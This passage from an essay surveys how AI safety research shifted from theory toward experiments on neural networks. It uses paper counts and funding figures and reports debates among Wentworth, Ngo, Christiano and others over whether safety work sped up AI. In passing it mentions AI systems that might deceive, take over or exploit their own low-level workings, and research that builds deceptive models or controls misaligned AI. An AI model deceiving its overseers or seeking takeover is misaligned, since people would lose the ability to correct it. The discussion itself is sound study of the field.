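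The number of safety papers grew from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. If 35 of the 2021 papers were theoretical, their share was 10%. The table shows how that share would have changed by 2025 for four possible numbers of theoretical papers that year.

| Theoretical papers in 2025 | Change in amount | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Down 43% | 0.5% |
| 35 | None | 0.9% |
| 105 | Three times as many | 2.8% |
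| 381 | Eleven times as many | 10% |

The number of theory papers tripled, even though theory's share fell from 10% to 2.8%.

The number of events under "foundations and strategy" in the event table hardly changed between 2005–2013 and 2024–2026, although their share of the total fell from 67% to 6%. The compiler recorded six such events out of nine in the first period, and about five out of 82, excluding grants, in the last. Since the first period lasted nine years and the last only two and a half, the yearly rate roughly tripled. The share fell because the compiler added dozens of events of other kinds, including 26 on governance, 12 on interpretability and 12 on evaluations.

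The category also covers much more than agent foundations, including forecasting and philosophical work on the long-term future. Most of its early events are the founding of institutes, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The drop from 67% to 6% is therefore very weak evidence of how much theoretical research people were doing.

There is better evidence that work on agent foundations in the narrow sense declined, since MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. But theoretical work as a whole may well have grown over the same years, since ARC, safety research using singular learning theory, and the ILIAD conferences all started after 2020.

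### Where the money went

The event table includes 79 grants and public programmes, worth $764 million in total. Philanthropic funders account for about $415 million, governments for $339 million and a fund set up by AI companies for $9 million. Funding rose from $128 million in the six years 2014–2019 to $335 million in the two and a half years from 2024.

Only part of this money can be divided by research tradition. The compiler put $326 million under "field-building", which covers fellowships, funds that make grants to others, and most of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. Another $84 million isn't tied to a particular research direction. More than half of the money could therefore have paid for theory, experiments or neither.

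Funding for formal verification is the easiest to separate, because ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has its own budget. That budget is about $74 million, roughly a tenth of all the recorded money. In the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, the six projects on logic, planning and proof received around $1 million in total, if their grants were of average size. Funding for proof-based safety research has therefore grown about 75-fold, though ARIA may not spend the whole budget and now directs much of it to cybersecurity. The five outputs in the 2025 review do not reflect this growth.

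The table's figure for interpretability, by contrast, understates the field's funding. It shows just over $1 million in grants across all years. Arb Research estimates that at least 100 people work on reverse-engineering networks, which is only one of the interpretability agendas it lists, so the grants would come to about $10,000 per person in total. Most of the money must come from other sources. AI companies pay their own interpretability teams, general grants to universities and non-profits can cover the work, and investors put $50 million into one interpretability company, Goodfire.

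Evaluations received $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Two thirds of that is the budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which the compiler counted entirely as evaluations funding. This overstates the funding, at least for the Canadian institute, because Arb Research also lists it as a funder of "unlearning". Redwood Research, which tests ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, received about $32 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund between 2021 and 2023.

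The total for American government programmes depends heavily on which ones are labelled AI safety. The table includes $20 million from the National Science Foundation for "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems", a programme that Arb Research lists as related to guaranteed safe AI. The only DARPA funding it includes is $10 million for GARD, a programme on making machine learning robust to attack. It omits DARPA's programmes on probabilistic programming and on verified software (HACMS), which DARPA did not present as AI safety but which safety researchers later relied on.

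One large grant can also change shares of funding. Open Philanthropy spent $6.6 million on technical safety in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. MIRI's grants equalled about 8% of the 2016 total and 9% of the 2017 total, but the 2017 total included $30 million for OpenAI. Without that money, MIRI's 2017 grant would have equalled 28%. More recent totals are less certain. Open Philanthropy's grants database shows about $28 million for technical safety in 2024, while the organisation has said it spent about $50 million.

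The largest gap in the funding record is spending inside companies. If the 500 or more people who work on iterative alignment each cost $200,000 a year, a modest assumption for this industry, together they cost at least $100 million a year. The grants and public programmes recorded since 2024 total about $134 million a year. Including company spending would therefore make experiments on language models a much larger share of the total.

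### The firmest figures

The next table compares the better figures. The 2015 percentages are shares of the 24 technical projects that the Future of Life Institute funded, and the 2025 percentages are shares of the 772 outputs.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers on arXiv per year | 351 (2021) | 3,813 (2025) |
| RLHF papers on arXiv per year | 25 (2021) | 1,777 (2025) |
| Interpretability papers on arXiv per year | 69 (2021) | 657 (2025) |
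| Work mainly on neural networks | 12% (2015) | About 82% (2025) |
| Logic, planning and formal proof | 25% (2015) | 0.6% (2025) |
| Theory without a particular design (2015), all theory (2025) | 8% (2015) | 8% (2025) |
| Budget for proof-based safety research | About $1 million (2015) | $74 million (from 2024) |

The 12% is a share of funded projects and the 82% is a share of published outputs, so the two are not directly comparable. The 82% combines the four largest groups of experimental work in the 2025 review (training, interpretability, evaluations, and the use of AI to supervise AI), and a few of those outputs are not really about neural networks. Deep learning was probably also scarcer among the 2015 grants than in safety research generally. The rise would still be very large after any plausible correction for these problems.

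Theory's share was 8% in both 2015 and 2025, partly by coincidence. The 2015 figure represents two projects, one of them MIRI's, and the 2025 category includes neural network theories that hardly existed in 2015. If the 2025 category included only the 20 outputs closest to MIRI's programme, its share would be under 3%.

### How much of the narrowing comes from the counting

The four datasets use very different definitions of safety research. Juric and colleagues found over 3,000 papers with the keyword "machine learning" up to 2019. The arXiv search returned only 351 safety papers for 2021, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept 383 from all years. Changing the definition can therefore affect the count as much as several years of growth.

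This affects formal verification most. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search could easily miss a paper on verifying neural networks that mentioned neither AI nor machine learning in its title, abstract or keywords. Much other verification research appears at conferences that few people associate with AI safety. Arb Research lists five outputs under guaranteed safe AI, but not the annual competition for verifying neural networks. Adding one paper for each of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition would raise the total to 18. About 80 more papers would bring verification to 10% of the enlarged list, but none of the datasets can show whether that many exist.

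Theory's small share is less sensitive to the definition. Excluding iterative alignment as product development raises theory from 8.4% to 8.9% of the outputs, and excluding evaluations as well raises it to 12%. But the 2025 review counts a forum post as much as a peer-reviewed paper, which favours theory.

Keyword searches also undercount older traditions, because researchers often named their subject long after they began to study it. The phrase "agent foundations" hardly appears on arXiv before 2024, a decade after MIRI published its agenda. MIRI also kept most of its results private from 2018, so a count of papers cannot show what its researchers did with several million dollars a year. Broad searches overcount popular subjects. When the compiler of the event table removed the bare word "interpretability" from one search, the number of papers fell severalfold, because the word had matched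 a large part of ordinary machine-learning research.

The event table is the weakest evidence for a decline. Its compiler took the early events from retrospective accounts and the later ones from far more detailed sources, and warns that the counts reflect what was collected. The table records no reward modelling events after 2017, although the arXiv search finds 1,777 papers on reward modelling and related methods in 2025. The single event for agent foundations after 2021 is an equally poor guide to how much research continued. The table is also not independent of the 2025 review, because the compiler took many of the research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from Arb Research's surveys.

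How concentrated safety research looks depends on whether work on RLHF counts, which is a judgement about its purpose. In 2017 RLHF was plainly safety research. Today companies use it, or methods like it, to make nearly every chatbot useful, and most of the people who improve it may not think of themselves as working on safety. Counting all their work makes safety research look far more concentrated than it was in 2015, while counting none of it leaves out one of the field's most successful results.

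A rough test suggests that labels cannot explain most of the change. Even if the 2025 review missed 200 outputs from older traditions, work on neural networks would still make up 65% of the list after they were added, compared with 12% of the 2015 projects. Two hundred is more than twice the number of outputs the review lists for theory, verification and assistance games together. Many of the missing verification papers would also be about neural networks, as every entry in the annual competition is. Counting the missing work would show that safety researchers still use a wider range of methods than the lists include, but most of those methods would be applied to neural networks.

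## Researchers' arguments over what the shift cost

Counting papers and grants can show that safety research moved to neural networks, but not whether it moved for good reasons. Researchers disagree about this, sometimes bitterly and mostly on LessWrong. Many are defending or regretting their own choices, so their accounts are not neutral, but readers can partly check their claims.

### Problems that produce results

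In December 2024 John Wentworth, a researcher who favours theory, compared his field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Yann LeCun had used the same image in 2017 against people who wanted theory first.

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) attributes the problem mainly to selection. In its example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get funding for a few months. Alice studies how to make a model report what it knows even if the sensors people would use to check it have been fooled. She comes to understand why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into AI governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He soon has some small but concrete results, which are easier to measure than a contribution to humanity's survival, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

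A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. In a field of 200 people, 100 start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, funders renew only the grants of people with results, who are 20% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one. After two years, 4 people are left on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one, so 94% of the field works on the easy problem. This would happen even if the hard problem were more important.

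Wentworth accepts that, under his model, the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. He assumes they are not and refers readers to other essays for the arguments. His model therefore explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that AI safety research did. It also fits theory's small share of the field better than it fits theory's absolute growth since 2020.

He adds two other explanations. The first is that some researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and turn to an easier version before thinking the hard part through. The second is that the head of an AI company who wants to be the first to build AGI will prefer a safety expert whose views seem to allow it.

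Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. Many newcomers came through student clubs of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks these clubs attracted fairly typical science and engineering students, and that the hard problems require roughly the ability of a physics postdoc. (He has only an undergraduate degree himself, and says he means the skills rather than the credential.) He wanted to recruit physicists and have them form a largely separate community, as he thought the ILIAD conference had begun to do.

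A later reviewer of his post said that he was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another reviewer found his account of recruitment insightful. None of the three gave figures.

### A castle in the clouds

One commenter held nearly the opposite view to Wentworth's, calling agent foundations "a castle in the clouds". The commenter thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment. Early arguments about dangerous AI relied on analogies with evolution and on simplifying assumptions, such as unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an agent and the world. Neural networks did not fit these assumptions, and researchers could look inside the networks. The commenter suspected that theory had stayed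 popular partly because it is more fun than running experiments.

The commenter's criticism is unfair to some of the theory, since MIRI also studied agents that are part of their world and reasoners with limited time. The commenter's better point is that even a correct theorem about ideal agents gave nobody a way to change a trained network. Open Philanthropy's advisers had similar doubts in 2016.

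Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, agreed with Wentworth that most alignment work was poor, but did not think this discredited the whole field. He recalled the language researchers who had insisted that neural networks learned only surface patterns, so building bigger ones would bring no progress towards real understanding. They were right about many of the networks' faults but missed how much progress was taking place. Gao estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS contribute nothing to general AI, yet AI advances quickly.

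Wentworth replied that every field produces poor work, but that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao answered that this had long been true of AI research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power. If Gao is right, a field can progress rapidly even when most of its researchers overlook or dislike important work.

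Gao then named interpretability as present-day work that might still be useful for much more capable systems. Wentworth agreed, and thought it could plausibly deal with the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seemed to have. But he dismissed most of Gao's other candidates, including experiments that deliberately produce deceptive models, as basically useless for aligning AI smarter than people. He wants work, experimental or not, that will still apply once the rest of the problem has been solved in ways nobody can yet foresee.

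Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was uncomfortable that Wentworth had used the conference in this argument. He considered theory neglected and possibly crucial, but could imagine many futures in which it comes too late and methods based on current AI succeed. He also worried that dismissing everyone else's research would make it harder to win support for theory.

### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

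Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment research merged with work on making AI more capable, and that people who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to speed up its development. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, where he worked on the safety team, and joined OpenAI in 2021. Even so, he thinks events have confirmed Christiano's forecast about prosaic AI, because companies are now much closer to AGI and have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence on the way.

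His evidence comes from three companies:

- **OpenAI.** Dario Amodei led the effort to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed a model they could talk to about human values. In 2021 a team that included several safety researchers built WebGPT, which could search the web. One argument for it was that a model that can look things up will be more honest. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT.
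- **DeepMind.** Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who came from OpenAI, persuaded the company to take language models seriously. In 2020 he helped start its first large one, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.
- **Anthropic.** Its first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that the company was creating the system it proposed to align.

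Ngo traces part of the problem to the choice Christiano set out in 2016 between aligning AI built with known methods and building a different kind of AI from a deeper understanding of intelligence. Ngo sees a third option, in which companies build neural networks without understanding them and researchers use a theory of agents to align them. He now works on agent foundations for this reason. He thinks the phrase "prosaic AI alignment" hid this option because it can mean either aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic means. Nobody has yet aligned a network this way, so his argument is a reason to try it but not evidence that theory would have worked.

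Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. He is more confident that many people achieved the opposite of what they intended and justified it with arguments too flexible to test. He includes himself among them. While writing the essay, he found that he had once downvoted a post critical of AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

He also withdrew his accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws. Readers had replied that OpenAI delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

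Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise capable AI, took the charge seriously. He said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices had made things worse, he should rethink his own career. But he was not convinced that they had. Many of the most obvious faults in AI products are failures of alignment, so he thinks progress on alignment will almost inevitably also make AI more profitable. A list of the ways safety research sped up AI leaves out whatever good it did. Marks pointed out that current models mostly don't cause the damage they could, and usually write out reasoning that people can monitor. Ngo agreed that several things had gone better than expected but attributed most of them to luck.

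Marks also defended Christiano's decision to begin with RLHF. If researchers had started with a more complicated method such as debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the success came from the debate or only from the human judgements that both methods use.

A reply from a *Safetywashing* researcher gives Ngo some support. *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, found that scores on about half the benchmarks it tested closely tracked models' general ability. A company could therefore report progress on safety after only making its model more capable. This confirms that safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, but it doesn't show that safety researchers caused much of the progress in AI.

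### Christiano's defence of RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) answered an earlier version of the charge less than two months after ChatGPT's release. He still stood behind his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, but warned against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He thought imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also expected safety research to account for only a small part of AI's progress, since few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up.

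Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT's effect equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that most of its success was due to RLHF. He estimated total investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra money would add 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka thought the extra money would do three to five times as much harm per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building AGI. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when analysts reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

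The evidence on how much RLHF mattered is mixed. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released one model that imitated the answers people had rated highest and another that used RLHF, which allows a rough comparison. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from RLHF, though the models may have differed in other ways. Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023 behaved so erratically that Habryka considered it unsellable. He took this as a sign that imitation was not good enough, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

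Ngo cites the InstructGPT experiment, in which people preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times its size. He says the larger model had already learned to imitate good answers, but the published comparison was with the original GPT-3, which had no such training. The smaller model had learned by imitation as well as RLHF, so the result does not show which method led people to prefer it.

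Christiano also argued that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and might have been persuaded not to do so. The argument that someone else would have done the work is weaker when that person is another safety researcher who reasons the same way, because each can use the other as an excuse when both could have declined.

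### Whether a slower start would have been safer

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have created an "overhang". People would have underestimated what AI could do for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He and others thought extra time was worth more once AI was already powerful than before.

Suppose researchers learn most from models that use between 10 and 100 units of computing power, and the supply triples every year. If companies always use the whole supply, researchers have 2.1 years with models in that range. If companies train only small models until the supply reaches 30 units and then use all of it, researchers have 1.1 years. In this example, using the whole supply from the start gives researchers an extra year with the most useful models.

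However, an early start can also attract money for chips. If that made the chip supply grow eightfold every year, the useful period would again last only 1.1 years, and powerful AI would arrive sooner. Ngo thinks something like this happened, and notes that five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and natural gas. He also complains that safety researchers used the argument to justify speeding up algorithms, then investment, then public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress.

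One commenter said the argument holds even if AI comes to improve its own software rapidly, because that improvement would be slower if fewer chips existed at the time. This is true, but it only matters if the early start did not increase the number of chips too much, and nobody knows how much ChatGPT increased it.

Estimates of the total effect vary widely. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks covered only the release of ChatGPT. A commenter on Ngo's essay, who was defending the safety community, guessed that the whole community had brought AI forward by at most two to four years.

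### Why other AI researchers took up alignment

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who worked on alignment before it was popular, was surprised that so few AI researchers took an interest out of curiosity, since the subject raised new and fundamental questions of the kind scientists usually love. Students at conferences kept telling him that they wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time.

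In Krueger's account, this changed from about 2020, when researchers saw that GPT-3 could do much more than they could easily get it to do. Alignment suddenly had commercial value. Within a few years, most of the field accepted that there was an alignment problem but denied that it could threaten humanity's existence. Krueger had mixed feelings about his subject's success. He had helped write a research agenda on learning rewards from people, and had insisted on including the limitation that a system trained this way may behave well without giving anyone good reason to trust it. He feared that researchers would solve alignment well enough to make AI very useful but not well enough to make it safe.

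The many applications for the 2015 grants are a partial counterexample. Alignment had little commercial value then, although the applicants were responding to an offer of money. Krueger also reports that the change had causes besides usefulness. From 2021, and especially in 2022, professors as experienced as he was began asking him what they should do about the risk of human extinction. The models had apparently convinced them after years of theoretical argument had failed to.

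### How the community forms its views

Krueger describes a discipline that ignored the safety community for years. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the community itself in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

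These activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues open with the example of a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In their spare time, the student reads papers on the same forums about making those models safer. A single community has influenced the student's idea of the problem, choice of career and sense of what good research is. Ahmed and colleagues add that the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, extended the community's reach in 2022, before his company went bankrupt.

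*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn that a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation risks becoming a monoculture. It criticises Ahmed and colleagues for not proposing minimum standards for research, and recommends that safety researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that safety researchers escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths.

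The quarrels over Wentworth's and Ngo's essays suggest that members of the community disagree about methods, and they openly call each other's life's work useless. They seem to have been more uniform in their reluctance to criticise powerful organisations. Ngo's vote against a critical post is a small first-hand example. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works but don't compare it with other research fields, so their study can't show whether it is unusually closed. They also don't test whether the community's habits led researchers to choose experiments over theory.

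### What experiments on current models can show

Much of the disagreement is about whether results from today's models will hold for far more capable ones. Marks describes a plan in which results only need to hold for one generation at a time. Each generation of AI must be safe enough not to take over, and capable and honest enough to help people make the next one safe. Under this plan, small improvements to current models are valuable because every later step depends on them.

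Ngo objects that nobody can measure how close an AI is to being able to take over, so the plan would seem to be working until it failed.

The evidence so far is mixed and covers only short steps. Some training methods carried over to larger models, but Claude's safety training did not carry over well from conversations to tasks where Claude acted on its own. Nobody can yet test whether results would carry over to a system that understands its tests better than the people who wrote them.

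Some theorists think experiments also look at the wrong level of detail. One commenter compared interpretability to studying a computer's operating system by measuring the electrical charge in its memory chips. The charge contains all the information, but it is easier to understand the system by looking at how it shares memory between programs. Another commenter replied that biologists had to study genes, as well as visible features such as noses, to explain why children resemble their parents. This commenter added that an AI might exploit its own low-level workings if it understood them better than people did. The first commenter answered that understanding those workings would not stop such an AI, but understanding what it wants might help people build one that would not try to exploit them.

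### Whether theory failed or lacked support

Ngo argues that a simple theory of a messy subject is always hard to imagine before somebody discovers it, as with motion before Newton or living things before Darwin. Another commenter added that very few people had seriously looked for such a theory of intelligence, compared with the enormous effort put into deep learning. But Ngo's examples are all successes, like those Soares gave for MIRI's research, and Ngo concedes that some fields have remained messy.

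MIRI's history does not settle the question. Its largest project failed, but that project tried to replace gradient descent and so did not test Ngo's proposal to apply theory to neural networks. One early contributor to the work on programs that use proofs to cooperate now regards agent foundations as extremely enjoyable mathematics that has little to do with aligning current AI. Ngo, who came to the subject later, believes that Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others are making very important progress.

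A better example of theory lacking support is a research group in Prague that studies how systems of many agents behave. According to Jan Kulveit, in early 2023 its members discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. They decided not to publish these ideas and continued with theory. Kulveit says the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026, though a reader pointed out that it had still received about $2 million. Kulveit attributes the trouble to people getting almost no credit for a step they chose not to take. Wentworth's model predicts the same outcome, but one group's account of its own finances is weak evidence for either explanation.

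Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, questioned whether more money for MIRI would have been good. Around 2013, MIRI planned to have a small team build an AI that would improve itself, and Dai knew of no clear sign that by 2016 it had given up on building AGI. A larger grant that year might have paid for the kind of race Ngo deplores. Ngo replied that MIRI meant to solve agent foundations first, so if the theory had failed, the plan would have stopped there without doing much harm.

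### Whether funders followed AI or shaped it

Safety funders did not steer the rest of the AI field toward deep learning. Deep learning had taken off before the first large round of safety grants, and few of those grants went to it. Google researchers with no connection to alignment invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies' spending on AI has since far exceeded every safety grant.

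Funders had more influence over which people and organisations gained from the change. Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI heavily in 2017, a year after refusing MIRI money to hire more researchers. Agent foundations was such a small field that a few more people could have made a considerable difference to it, though they might not have discovered anything useful.

Judging these decisions depends on what would have happened otherwise. One commenter on Ngo's essay imagined that everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the companies for 15 years. In that scenario, Google, Facebook and many universities would still have worked on AI, probably more slowly, but the people in charge might never have thought about the risk of extinction and would have had less reason to listen to outsiders who warned them about it. Ngo thinks such comparisons, including his own, leave so much room for wishful thinking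 that people should distrust them by default. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who questioned him on this point, saw no good substitute for them, because people deciding where to work still have to guess what their choice will change.
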